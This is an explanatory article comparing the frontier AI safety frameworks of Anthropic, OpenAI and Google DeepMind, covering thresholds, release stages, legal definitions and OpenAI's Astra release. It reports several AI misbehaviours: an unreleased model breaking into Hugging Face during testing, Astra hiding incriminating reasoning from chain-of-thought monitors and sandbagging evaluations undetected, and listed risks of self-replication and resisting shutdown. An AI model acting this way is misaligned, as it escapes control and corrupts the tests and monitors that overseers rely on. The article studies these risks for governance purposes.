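# How frontier AI safety frameworks sort risks into checks before release and monitoring after it

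## What the three frameworks are and when they apply

A frontier AI safety framework is a company's published policy for assessing and limiting the most severe risks of its most capable models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the leading developers, each have one. All three have published a threshold for help with biological weapons, which describes how much a model must be able to help a would-be attacker before the company takes special precautions. None has published a threshold for a chatbot that deepens a user's despair. The companies address that harm through usage policies, ordinary testing and monitoring after release.

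The three frameworks are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Each company lists a few catastrophic harms and sets a capability threshold for each harm, which is a described level of model ability that triggers specified safeguards or analysis. All three lists include help with biological weapons and the automation of AI research, but the other entries differ. None of the companies presents its list as complete. Anthropic leaves other concerns to its Usage Policy (its rules for customers) and its research on societal impacts. OpenAI refers to a wider "safety stack" that also deals with harms that don't meet the framework's criteria, and Google DeepMind describes its framework as a complement to Google's broader responsibility practices.

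Thresholds of this type suit harms that most people lack the skill to cause. Few people know how to make a biological weapon, so a model that could teach others could enable more people to make one, and testers can check when a model reaches that point. But a chatbot needs no rare skill to make a despairing person feel worse. Whether it does depends on its manner, the user and how long they talk, and a scale of abilities has no obvious place for these factors.

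### The stages at which a check can fall

A company can check a model at any of several stages. During training, the developer saves intermediate versions of the model. In internal deployment, employees use the model, whether or not the public ever will. Limited external access may come next, such as for a few trusted testers; Google calls this a "low-risk external deployment". General release opens the model to the broader public. From then on, the company can monitor how people use it, collect incident reports and act on them. The most drastic response is usually a rollback, in which the company withdraws a model or an update and restores an earlier version.

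More people can usually reach the model at each stage, which is the obvious reason to check it before general release. Internal use can also be dangerous. Google has a separate category for "high-risk internal deployments", such as employees using a model to build security infrastructure or to automate AI research. One worry about these deployments is misalignment, a model's pursuit of aims that its developers did not intend, which can do damage even if the model has no outside customers. *Managing frontier AI risk*, an OpenAI post from November 2026, has a heading for each stage: sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, protection against misuse and misalignment "at scale" once outsiders have access, and finally incident response.

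Companies make separate decisions about these stages. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). A pause on general release does not by itself stop training or internal use.

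METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has compared the safety policies of many developers. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists timetables for evaluation before deployment, during training and after deployment as a shared feature, but the three companies' timetables are rather different.

Google carries out a full capability assessment before the first external deployment of a new model. It repeats the assessment for later versions only if the model has gained abilities that could undermine the earlier case for accepting its risks. It may also skip the assessment for trusted testers, provided that an internal governance body accepts the remaining risk. OpenAI tests models both during development and before deployment. A model at the High threshold must have safeguards before deployment, and one at the Critical threshold must also have them during development, whether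 or not OpenAI plans to release it.

Anthropic assesses risk mainly on a schedule, publishing a Risk Report every three to six months on all its publicly deployed models and certain internal ones. It states that these reports will not accompany each new release. It adds an analysis between reports if it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public, or if it finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than its predecessors, from misalignment or from automated research. In the second case, it gives itself 30 days. "A check before release" therefore fairly describes the usual case at OpenAI and Google, but it fits Anthropic more loosely, because much of Anthropic's published assessment covers models that people are already using.

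### From threshold to decision

The three companies follow similar enough steps from a threshold to a decision that one example can illustrate all three. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it can give meaningful help to "novices", people with only a basic technical background, in creating known threats. OpenAI measures this help against what novices could have done with the tools available in 2021. Suppose a new model might be close to this threshold.

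The threshold is based on a threat model, which describes how an attacker could use the AI model to cause a catastrophe. Google explains the reasoning most clearly. Its staff analyse the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then define the threshold as the minimal set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm through one of them.

Next, testers evaluate the model by trying to draw out its full ability, because an attacker may try harder than they do. Google gives the model extra tools and computing power for this purpose, and sets "alert thresholds" a little below the real ones so that a model does not cross a real threshold unnoticed between assessments. A poor result is hard to interpret, since the model may lack the ability or the testers may have failed to find it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* therefore treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what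 the model can do. OpenAI reports that it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule this out.

If the model falls below every threshold, the process mostly ends. Google considers such a model acceptable for further development and deployment because it should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to a catastrophe. The evaluation's accuracy matters a great deal, because if it wrongly places a model below every threshold, nobody checks under the framework whether the safeguards are good enough.

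If a model reaches the threshold, the company builds safeguards, which are measures that make the harm less likely. Anthropic's safeguards against biological misuse include classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers), exemptions for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the defences, and security controls against theft of the model. Anthropic (2026), in the published history of its policy, describes a more detailed plan from October 2024 with four layers: access controls, classifiers that filter in real time, slower classifiers that check completed conversations for threats, and a procedure for finding and fixing "jailbreaks" (tricks for getting past a model's restrictions).

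Half of those layers operate after release, so checks before release and monitoring after it are not fully separate. For a listed harm, the company's checks before release must include showing that its monitoring will catch what its filters miss. The company may also monitor for unlisted harms, but no framework requires it to show beforehand that this monitoring is adequate.

Google then assesses residual risk, the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. It considers how well the safeguards hold up in tests, how many people will have access, how often people have attempted this kind of misuse before, and what other public models already offer. The last of these is marginal risk. If a competitor's model has the same ability and weaker defences, releasing another adds little danger, so a model could be unacceptable one year and acceptable the next with the same safeguards. For its main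 thresholds, Google also wants a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk has fallen to an acceptable level.

The last step is deciding whether to release the model. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the process. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determination. They need explicit approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body in the company's governance, when an argument from marginal risk plays a major part. Google names only "the appropriate governance function". In all three cases, the decision lies inside the company that wants to release the model, and Google concedes that its assessments "will often involve some level of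 subjective analysis". The decision can change later, since Google may revise the safety case based on what it learns from monitoring.

### Open weights

Nearly everything after the evaluation step assumes that the developer keeps control of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. When customers use a model through the developer's website or programming interface, the weights stay on computers the developer controls, so the developer can tighten a filter overnight, close an account or take the model down.

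Some developers release models with open weights, which anyone can download. The developer cannot roll back copies on machines it does not control, or monitor how people use them. Google points out that someone with the weights may also be able to remove safeguards trained into the model or deployed alongside it.

Theft of the weights has much the same result, so all three frameworks include security measures for weights as well as limits on what users can do. Google's security rules still allow it to publish the weights of a model that lacks the recommended level of security if it judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". Google sets no numerical test for that judgement, but a model at a misuse threshold must still meet the separate requirement to reduce residual risk before external deployment.

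### How the frameworks developed

The idea of such policies came from METR, as OpenAI acknowledges. Anthropic published the first of the three frameworks in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Governments were asking for such commitments at the time, and OpenAI (2025) reported on its framework when describing the voluntary commitments it had made at the AI summits in Bletchley and Seoul. All three companies have since rewritten their frameworks.

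| Company | Framework | First version | Version in force, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 19 September 2023 | 3.4, effective 8 July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | 2, dated 15 April 2025; rewrite under way |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework | 17 May 2024 | 3.1, published 17 April 2026 |

Anthropic has made the largest substantive change. Earlier versions of its framework tied thresholds to required safeguards and committed the company to reducing its own models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it gave up that unconditional commitment. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and writes that it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations alone. Its reason is a collective action problem: if careful developers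 paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That is a serious argument, but the change means that crossing one of Anthropic's thresholds no longer guarantees all the precautions Anthropic itself thinks the threshold calls for. The company still promises to delay development and deployment in some circumstances, for example when it has a clear lead.

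Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 of its policy as current on a page last updated on 2 December. The company is also preparing another framework, on how fast AI development should go, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

OpenAI's framework is the least settled. In August 2026 the company announced a rewrite, saying that the framework, most of which dates to 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it was concerned because an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing, and because early signs showed that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for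 cyberattacks. OpenAI kept using the existing thresholds in the meantime. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it declared Astra its first model to meet a Critical threshold. It does not appear to have published the new framework by early December.

### Voluntary policies and legal duties

The frameworks are voluntary. Each company wrote its own list of risks and its own thresholds, and can change them. Laws now require large developers to publish such documents, but the companies have mostly complied through separate texts. Anthropic, for example, addresses California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) in separate compliance documents and keeps its own plain-language definition of "catastrophic risk" for its Responsible Scaling Policy.

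OpenAI published its counterpart, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026. It maps the company's practice to the Californian act and to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach, and says the newer document applies the relevant parts to specific legal obligations. The newer document sets a far lower bar for severe harm, which includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. It also adds harmful manipulation, such as election interference, which has no threshold in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI argues there that many manipulation risks are best addressed by measures such as monitoring after release, rather than by testing the model beforehand.

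## How a harm gets on the list

Of the three companies, only OpenAI sets a numerical threshold for the harms its framework covers. It counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI explains in a footnote that it chose this high bar so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size.

OpenAI identifies harms through what it calls a holistic assessment, which draws on its own research and on advice from academics, industry bodies and the US government. If the assessment finds a real risk of severe harm, OpenAI may put the capability behind it into one of two groups. Tracked Categories have thresholds, and OpenAI measures them at every deployment the framework covers. Research Categories do not have thresholds yet, so a harm can be severe without having a threshold. The three Tracked Categories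 are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is a model's ability to speed up AI research, including research that makes the model itself more capable.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI makes a capability a Tracked Category if it creates a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". It defines each of these criteria, which it based partly on a framework by Meta.

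A risk is plausible if OpenAI can identify a causal pathway from the capability to a severe harm. For a biological attack, the pathway runs from the first idea to the release of the agent, and OpenAI tests how much a model can help at each stage. The five criteria don't include how likely anyone is to follow the pathway. OpenAI considers likelihood later, when it judges whether its safeguards are good enough. That order makes sense for new risks, which OpenAI says may call for significant safeguards even if the harm has never happened.

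A risk is severe if, under a plausible threat model, it would lead to harm above OpenAI's threshold. This criterion overlaps so much with the first that few risks, if any, could meet only one of them.

The measurable criterion differs because it depends on the state of testing as much as on the harm. OpenAI must be able to build or adopt tests whose results closely track the potential for severe harm. A dangerous ability that nobody yet knows how to test fails this criterion, however bad its consequences would be. The rule is practical because a threshold is of little use if testers cannot tell when a model has crossed it. But it also means a harm's absence from the list does not show that the harm is small.

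An outcome is net new if nobody could bring it about with existing tools and without frontier AI. OpenAI suggests comparing against the tools of 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. An outcome also counts as new if AI makes it possible on a larger scale, at a lower cost or for a different kind of attacker. For example, governments had made biological weapons long before 2021, but a model that let a novice make them would still create a net new risk.

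If OpenAI compared each model only with the one before, instead of using a fixed date, small improvements could add up to a dangerous ability without any single step looking new. The other companies also compare with the past. Google measures added harm from misuse against a world without generative AI, and for novel weapons Anthropic suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A competitor's current model counts later, when a company considers marginal risk in deciding whether to release.

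An outcome meets the last criterion if people feel its severe harm immediately, or if that harm is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists. A cyberattack that cut off a country's electricity could meet the first condition even if engineers restored the supply within days, so a harm that can be undone may still qualify. A disease that spread slowly at first, with no vaccine or treatment, could meet the second.

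### Research Categories

A capability that fails one or more of these criteria can become a Research Category if it could still cause or contribute to severe harm. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post in which OpenAI announced the system, says that Tracked Categories already have mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards, while the company is still working out threat models and tests for Research Categories. OpenAI promises to do that work with outside experts, share summaries of its findings where feasible, and have its Safety Advisory Group review the results periodically.

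There are five Research Categories. Long-range autonomy is a model's ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. Autonomous replication and adaptation is its ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources. Sandbagging is performing worse in safety tests than in real use. The other two are undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons.

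Some of these, such as sandbagging, would not hurt anyone directly. Sandbagging is on the list because it would make every other test less trustworthy, including the tests for biological weapons. OpenAI suggests finding test methods that overcome it, or else assuming a conservative upper limit for what the model can really do. A Research Category can therefore affect how OpenAI handles a model, even though no threshold triggers the response.

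Severity alone does not put a harm on the list. A working nuclear weapon would clear OpenAI's severity bar more easily than almost anything else, yet in April 2025 the company moved the category off its tracked list. It gave two main reasons. Building a weapon requires fissile material and specialised equipment that a chatbot cannot supply, which makes the pathway less plausible. Much of the necessary knowledge is also classified, so the risk is harder to measure because OpenAI cannot fully study it outside a classified setting. Google's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, by contrast, also cover radiological and nuclear ones.

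When OpenAI split up Model Autonomy, a broader category in the first version of its framework, it kept AI self-improvement as a Tracked Category and made the remaining parts Research Categories. It argued that self-improvement presents a plausible, net new and potentially irremediable risk, because AI capabilities could accelerate in a way that is hard to track. New risks could then emerge faster than the company's oversight could identify and reduce them. Faster research does not itself kill thousands of people, so OpenAI evidently accepts an indirect path to severe harm, at least in this case.

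### Severity without numbers

Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, to refer to the most severe potential harms from advanced AI, such as existential threats and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. It gives no general figure for deaths or damage. The closest it comes is a footnote on novel chemical and biological weapons whose consequences could be comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. That pandemic killed millions of people, so Anthropic's bar for this threshold seems to be well above OpenAI's "thousands".

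Some of Anthropic's other thresholds cover reasonable concerns that would be hard to express in deaths. One concerns AI systems that could, through sabotage, permanently and substantially raise the chance of a later global catastrophe, even if nobody died at the time. Another concerns the automation of research in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power. But without a numerical threshold, an outsider cannot tell whether Anthropic would regard a medium-sized harm as catastrophic.

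Ease of measurement also affects Anthropic's choices, although the company has no formal criterion for it. Anthropic names energy, robotics, weapons development and AI as examples of fields where automated research could be dangerous. For now it evaluates only AI research, partly because that is easier to assess.

Google describes its selection process in general terms. It considers a wide range of risks, drawing on its own taxonomies and expertise and on outside research, and picks the domains where it thinks significant or severe risks are most likely to arise. Google therefore considers likelihood when it selects domains, whereas OpenAI's five criteria do not include it. Google then sorts harms by severity. A Critical Capability Level (CCL) marks a heightened risk of "severe" harm, while a Tracked Capability Level (TCL), which Google added in April 2026, marks a heightened risk of harm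 that is "significant" but not severe. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, a post later updated to cover TCLs, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain that these lower levels should help the company spot less extreme risks sooner.

Google does not quantify "significant" or "severe". In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, objected that the two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are nearly identical apart from the adjective, and that the framework does not explain how to tell a significant harm from a severe one. The critic also welcomed the lower levels as a way to manage risks before they become severe. Both points are fair, because the lower level widens the range of harms that get a formal assessment, but only Google knows where that range begins and ends.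 Only two of Google's risk domains have a lower level, and cyberattacks and manipulation are not among them.

### The bars in California and New York

Legislators have been more exact. California's SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing more than $1 billion of property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident, and it must come about in one of three ways:

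- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The act also excludes risks from information a model outputs if that information is publicly accessible, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). This exclusion resembles OpenAI's net new criterion. Under both, availability from another AI model is not enough to exclude a risk. The act also exempts lawful activity by the federal government.

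The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same figures, three routes and exclusions. It adds that a fall in the value of equity is not a loss of property, so a stock market crash would not count towards the $1 billion. New York's governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

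California and New York both started with a higher threshold. An earlier draft of SB 53 required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The version of the RAISE Act that New York enacted in December 2025 set the threshold at at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The exact number appears to be a matter of judgement, and legislators could revise it again.

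The legal definitions determine which risks a large developer's published framework must cover. The developer must also describe the capability thresholds it uses for those risks, which the definitions do not specify.

To see how far the thresholds for listing a harm differ, suppose an attacker uses expert-level help from a model to make a chemical weapon and kills 200 people with it.

| Document | People harmed | Financial damage | Would 200 deaths meet the bar? |
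|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 dead | $1 billion | Yes |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | No general figure | No figure | Probably not |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework | No figure for "severe" or "significant" | No figure | Unclear whether severe or only significant |
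| California, SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion, excluding lost equity value | Yes |

If "thousands" means at least 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, OpenAI's threshold is about 40 times the legal one for casualties and 200 times for economic damage.

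The "No" in the first row matters less than it may seem to, because OpenAI uses severity to decide which capabilities to track. Once it tracks one, the threshold describes what a model can do. The High threshold for biological and chemical weapons is about helping novices create known threats and doesn't mention a number of deaths. A model that could give a novice the help in this example might well cross it, even though the attack would not be a severe harm by OpenAI's definition.

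Whether 200 deaths legally count as a catastrophic risk depends heavily on how the people die. If a hacker directed a model through an attack on hospital computers and 200 patients died, the clause on cyberattacks would probably not apply, because a human supervised the model. If 200 people took their own lives after separate conversations with a chatbot, neither state would count the deaths as a catastrophic risk, because they did not arise from a single incident. OpenAI's definition of severe harm does not require a single incident, so thousands of separate deaths could in principle meet it. The risk would still have to meet the other criteria before OpenAI tracked it.

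### Persuasion

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made opposite decisions about persuasion. OpenAI's first framework included thresholds for it. The highest described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added a threshold for "harmful manipulation" five months later.

OpenAI's safety framework no longer treats mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, but the company wrote that it would handle the risk by other means. Its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, prohibits using its products to manipulate political views. The company also restricts the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, investigates influence operations, and studies how its models affect users' emotional well-being. News coverage, including Goldman and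 Kahn's (2025) report for Fortune, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, made the decision sound like a change of mind about the danger.

OpenAI also gave two reasons for leaving persuasion out of the framework. It believes that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", such as standards and laws for showing where content came from. And it said that the risks do not fit the framework's criteria, which rest on a specific definition of severe harm, but it did not say which criteria they fail.

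For example, a hostile group might use a model to talk millions of people out of taking a vaccine during an epidemic.

This risk is plausible in OpenAI's sense because there is an identifiable path from persuasion to vaccine refusal to death, and thousands could die if the disease were dangerous enough. It is also arguably net new. People spread false claims about vaccines long before 2021, but a small group could not then hold a private, tailored conversation with each of several million people. OpenAI's criterion explicitly allows a risk to be new because of its scale, its cost or who the attacker is.

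Measurement is more difficult. Researchers can ask people what they believe before and after a conversation with a model, but they can't easily estimate deaths from the answers, because the number depends on how many people the model reaches, whom else they listen to and what they hear afterwards. People who test biological capabilities also have to extrapolate from the laboratory to an attack, but they can check whether the model gets the technical steps right.

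The fifth criterion also fits poorly, because the harm would be neither immediate nor clearly beyond remedy. The deaths would come over weeks or months, which would give doctors and health authorities time to respond to the campaign. A campaign in the last days before an election, however, would leave much less time.

If this analysis is right, the best arguments for removing persuasion from the tracked list are about measurability and speed. OpenAI's argument about societal solutions is weaker because it applies equally to harms that OpenAI does track. In its guidelines, OpenAI calls for better public policy and pandemic preparedness for the Critical biological threshold, and for better policies and tools for defence against cyberattacks. In both cases, OpenAI treats society's response as an addition to its own thresholds.

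In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar objection. He accepted that many aspects of persuasion require a societal response, but denied that this "gets OpenAI off the hook". He also put the question to OpenAI's o3 model, which answered that the company's argument was coherent but unconvincing and recommended restoring persuasion at least as a Research Category. A chatbot's opinion of its maker's policy is weak evidence, but the recommendation points to a gap in OpenAI's explanation. Research Categories are for risks that fail the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm, so difficulty of measurement is a reason to put persuasion there. To justify leaving it out of both groups, OpenAI also needs to argue that persuasion has little potential for severe harm or that its other policies deal with it better.

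#### Google DeepMind's exploratory threshold

A model reaches Google's threshold for harmful manipulation if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour over the course of their interactions with it, in high-stakes contexts that Google has identified. The change must also be likely enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported that Google had added harmful manipulation to its framework, along with the risk that models might try to stop humans from shutting them down or modifying them.

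According to Flynn and colleagues, the threshold builds on Google's research into how generative AI manipulates people, but the company labels the threshold "exploratory" and warns that it may change substantially. In March 2026, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) introduced the company's new findings on AI's ability to alter people's thoughts and behaviour in negative and deceptive ways. Three weeks later, the new version of the framework still described the research as nascent. Google is evidently willing to publish a threshold before it has a settled way of measuring whether a model has reached it.

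Google agrees that manipulation tends to do its damage slowly. It cites the "lower velocity" of the harm and the viability of social defences, much the same considerations that count against persuasion under OpenAI's fifth criterion. But Google lists the harm anyway, and uses its slowness as a reason not to recommend the most expensive security for the model's weights. At OpenAI, a slow and remediable harm does not qualify for tracking, so the two companies could agree on every fact about manipulation and still reach opposite decisions about whether to list it.

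Their positions have moved slightly closer since then. In May 2026 harmful manipulation reappeared in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European rules. The European rules are the likelier reason, because the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53 doesn't mention manipulation. OpenAI divides the other risks in the framework into three capability tiers, but sets none for manipulation. Like Google, it calls its approach exploratory, and it says it is still at an early stage of working out how to assess the risk.

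#### The case for a short list

OpenAI gives the most general defence of leaving harms out in a footnote about its high bar, where it argues that a narrow list concentrates attention on the worst risks. Anthropic similarly says it does not expand its policy to cover every obligation it faces because it wants the policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most.

Every threshold needs a threat model, a set of tests and people to interpret the results, and few people can do this work well. At OpenAI, a single group reviews the threat models, the test results and the safeguards. If it also had to review thresholds for dozens of lesser harms, it would have less time to review the risks from biological weapons. A threshold without a reliable test could even do damage, because a company could announce that a model had passed when the test had missed the real problem.

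The argument works best for harms that are clearly smaller than the ones on the list. It is less convincing for persuasion, which OpenAI once considered serious enough to track. A Research Category would have required much less attention than a Tracked one, and OpenAI already has five, including one for nuclear weapons, which it admits it cannot fully study. Google's exploratory threshold is another option that needs little attention, but it may not constrain Google much. There is no published figure for severe harm and no settled test, so Google's own staff decide whether a model has crossed the threshold.

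## What must be shown before release

A company that lists a harm commits to testing for it, but must still decide what test results and safeguards would justify a release. OpenAI and Google each check whether a particular model's safeguards are good enough. Anthropic had a similar check until February 2026, when it switched to periodic Risk Reports.

### OpenAI's two reports

OpenAI's check applies to any deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks OpenAI has not already addressed. This includes every frontier model it plans to release and any big change in how people can use an existing model, such as publishing its weights or letting customers fine-tune it (train it further on their own data).

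OpenAI's High thresholds describe abilities that significantly increase an existing danger, while its Critical thresholds describe abilities that create a qualitatively new one. The High threshold in biology and chemistry concerns help to novices, which OpenAI worries would make terrorist attacks with known weapons more likely and more frequent. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit large-scale attacks. It might do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of software flaws that matter in practice.

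Both descriptions leave a lot to judgement. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic of the 2025 version pointed out that the biological threshold does not specify what share of novices a model must be able to help. The share could be 0.01% or 100%, so among a million people with basic scientific training, anywhere from 100 to all of them could make a weapon. The critic also objected to basing the cyber threshold on automation, because a model could make human hackers far more productive before it automated their work.

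Testing begins with automated evaluations, which OpenAI calls "scalable" because they can keep up with frequent releases. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI sets beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical. The biological tests include questions on solving laboratory problems and check whether the model can use relevant tools, for example to order materials online. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its most powerful settings.

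These evaluations measure proxies. A model that answers questions about laboratory work well may still be of little use to someone doing that work. OpenAI therefore periodically supplements them with "deep dives", such as laboratory experiments, consultations with experts, or attempts by specialists to extract dangerous help. It does this partly to check that the automated tests still measure the right thing.

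The Safety Advisory Group receives the results in a Capabilities Report. It can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for a deep dive before deciding. The group considers how sound the tests were as well as the scores.

OpenAI has sometimes prepared for a threshold before a model reached it. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 on a capture-the-flag exercise, a hacking contest in which players break into systems to find hidden text. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI announced that it would plan as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High in that category. It had already rated ChatGPT Agent High in biology in July 2025.

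A model over the High threshold needs a second document, the Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the release could lead to severe harm and, for each, gives the safeguards, evidence that they work and an estimate of the residual risk. To show that safeguards against malicious users are sufficient, OpenAI can argue that the model robustly refuses dangerous requests, that monitors will catch offenders before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale, or that everyone with access is trustworthy. Many safeguards carry over from one model to the next, so OpenAI expects most releases to need few new ones.

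The argument from monitoring works better for some harms than others. A company might notice a gang of hackers after its first few break-ins and limit the damage by closing the gang's accounts. Monitoring is far less reassuring if the first successful misuse could start an epidemic. The critic raises a similar problem with the frequency of jailbreaks in earlier releases, which OpenAI also allows as evidence. A low frequency is good evidence if a catastrophe would require misuse by a hundred different groups, but not if a single group would be enough.

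After reading the Safeguards Report, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest stronger ones or different release conditions. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

The standard throughout is that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI gives no probability or success rate for this. The critic calls the standard nearly meaningless, because adequate safeguards would sufficiently minimise the risk at any level of danger. That seems right, since two reviewers could agree about all the evidence and still disagree about whether the safeguards were sufficient, without either misreading the framework. The critic also advises readers to assume that OpenAI will do whatever its leadership wants. The evidence for that is more mixed, as the release of Astra shows.

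#### The release of Astra

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. The first public warning about Astra's abilities came on 7 August, when OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability.

By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. It had scored perfectly on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Since Astra might have seen the answers during training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, a widely used program for running JavaScript. Astra did much better on this version than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-defended browser and combined several flaws in a well-defended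 operating system to turn an ordinary user's permissions into full control.

The published evidence about the safeguards was thinner. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI relies on other layers, including classifiers and wider monitoring of high-risk users, to catch the requests Astra doesn't refuse. It also restricted Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first, and planned to extend them through a programme called Daybreak Blue to people who defend computer systems. On this basis it judged that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk.

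It is unclear what standard Astra met. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI had not yet specified which safeguards would be adequate at the Critical level, and it expected to update the document before it had a model that capable. It released Astra before publishing an update. In its September announcement, OpenAI said the safeguards had to deal with both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself, but it did not say how effective they had to be against either.

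OpenAI published an unfavourable result about one of its defences, which is to monitor the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts). According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over this reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. OpenAI stressed that these results came mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate restrictions overall. Although this layer of protection had become weaker, OpenAI released Astra because it judges its safeguards as a whole.

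OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections. The delay is some evidence that its safety framework can constrain it. But outsiders cannot tell whether the Safety Advisory Group forced the delay or leadership would have chosen it anyway, and they don't know whether the group asked for anything it did not get.

Independent testing could help with this. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI decides when a release warrants outside evaluation. In November 2026, too late for Astra's release, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced four organisations that will evaluate its alignment work, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. They are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

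### Google's alert thresholds and safety cases

Like OpenAI, Google measures what a model can do and then judges the safeguards, but it has thought more about the time between tests. It runs "early warning evaluations" to see how close a model is to each Critical Capability Level (CCL), and sets an alert threshold below each CCL to leave a safety buffer. For example, if a score of 80 put a model at a CCL and Google expected gains of up to 10 points before its next full assessment, it could set the alert threshold at 70.

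The critic of OpenAI's framework wanted it to include this type of safety buffer too. OpenAI promises to test before deployment, but the critic writes that the company has rushed tests in the past to avoid delaying a release. With a large enough buffer, a company could do its most careful testing on an earlier version and rely on the buffer to cover later improvements. Google says it may test more often or adjust the alert threshold if models improve too quickly for the existing buffer.

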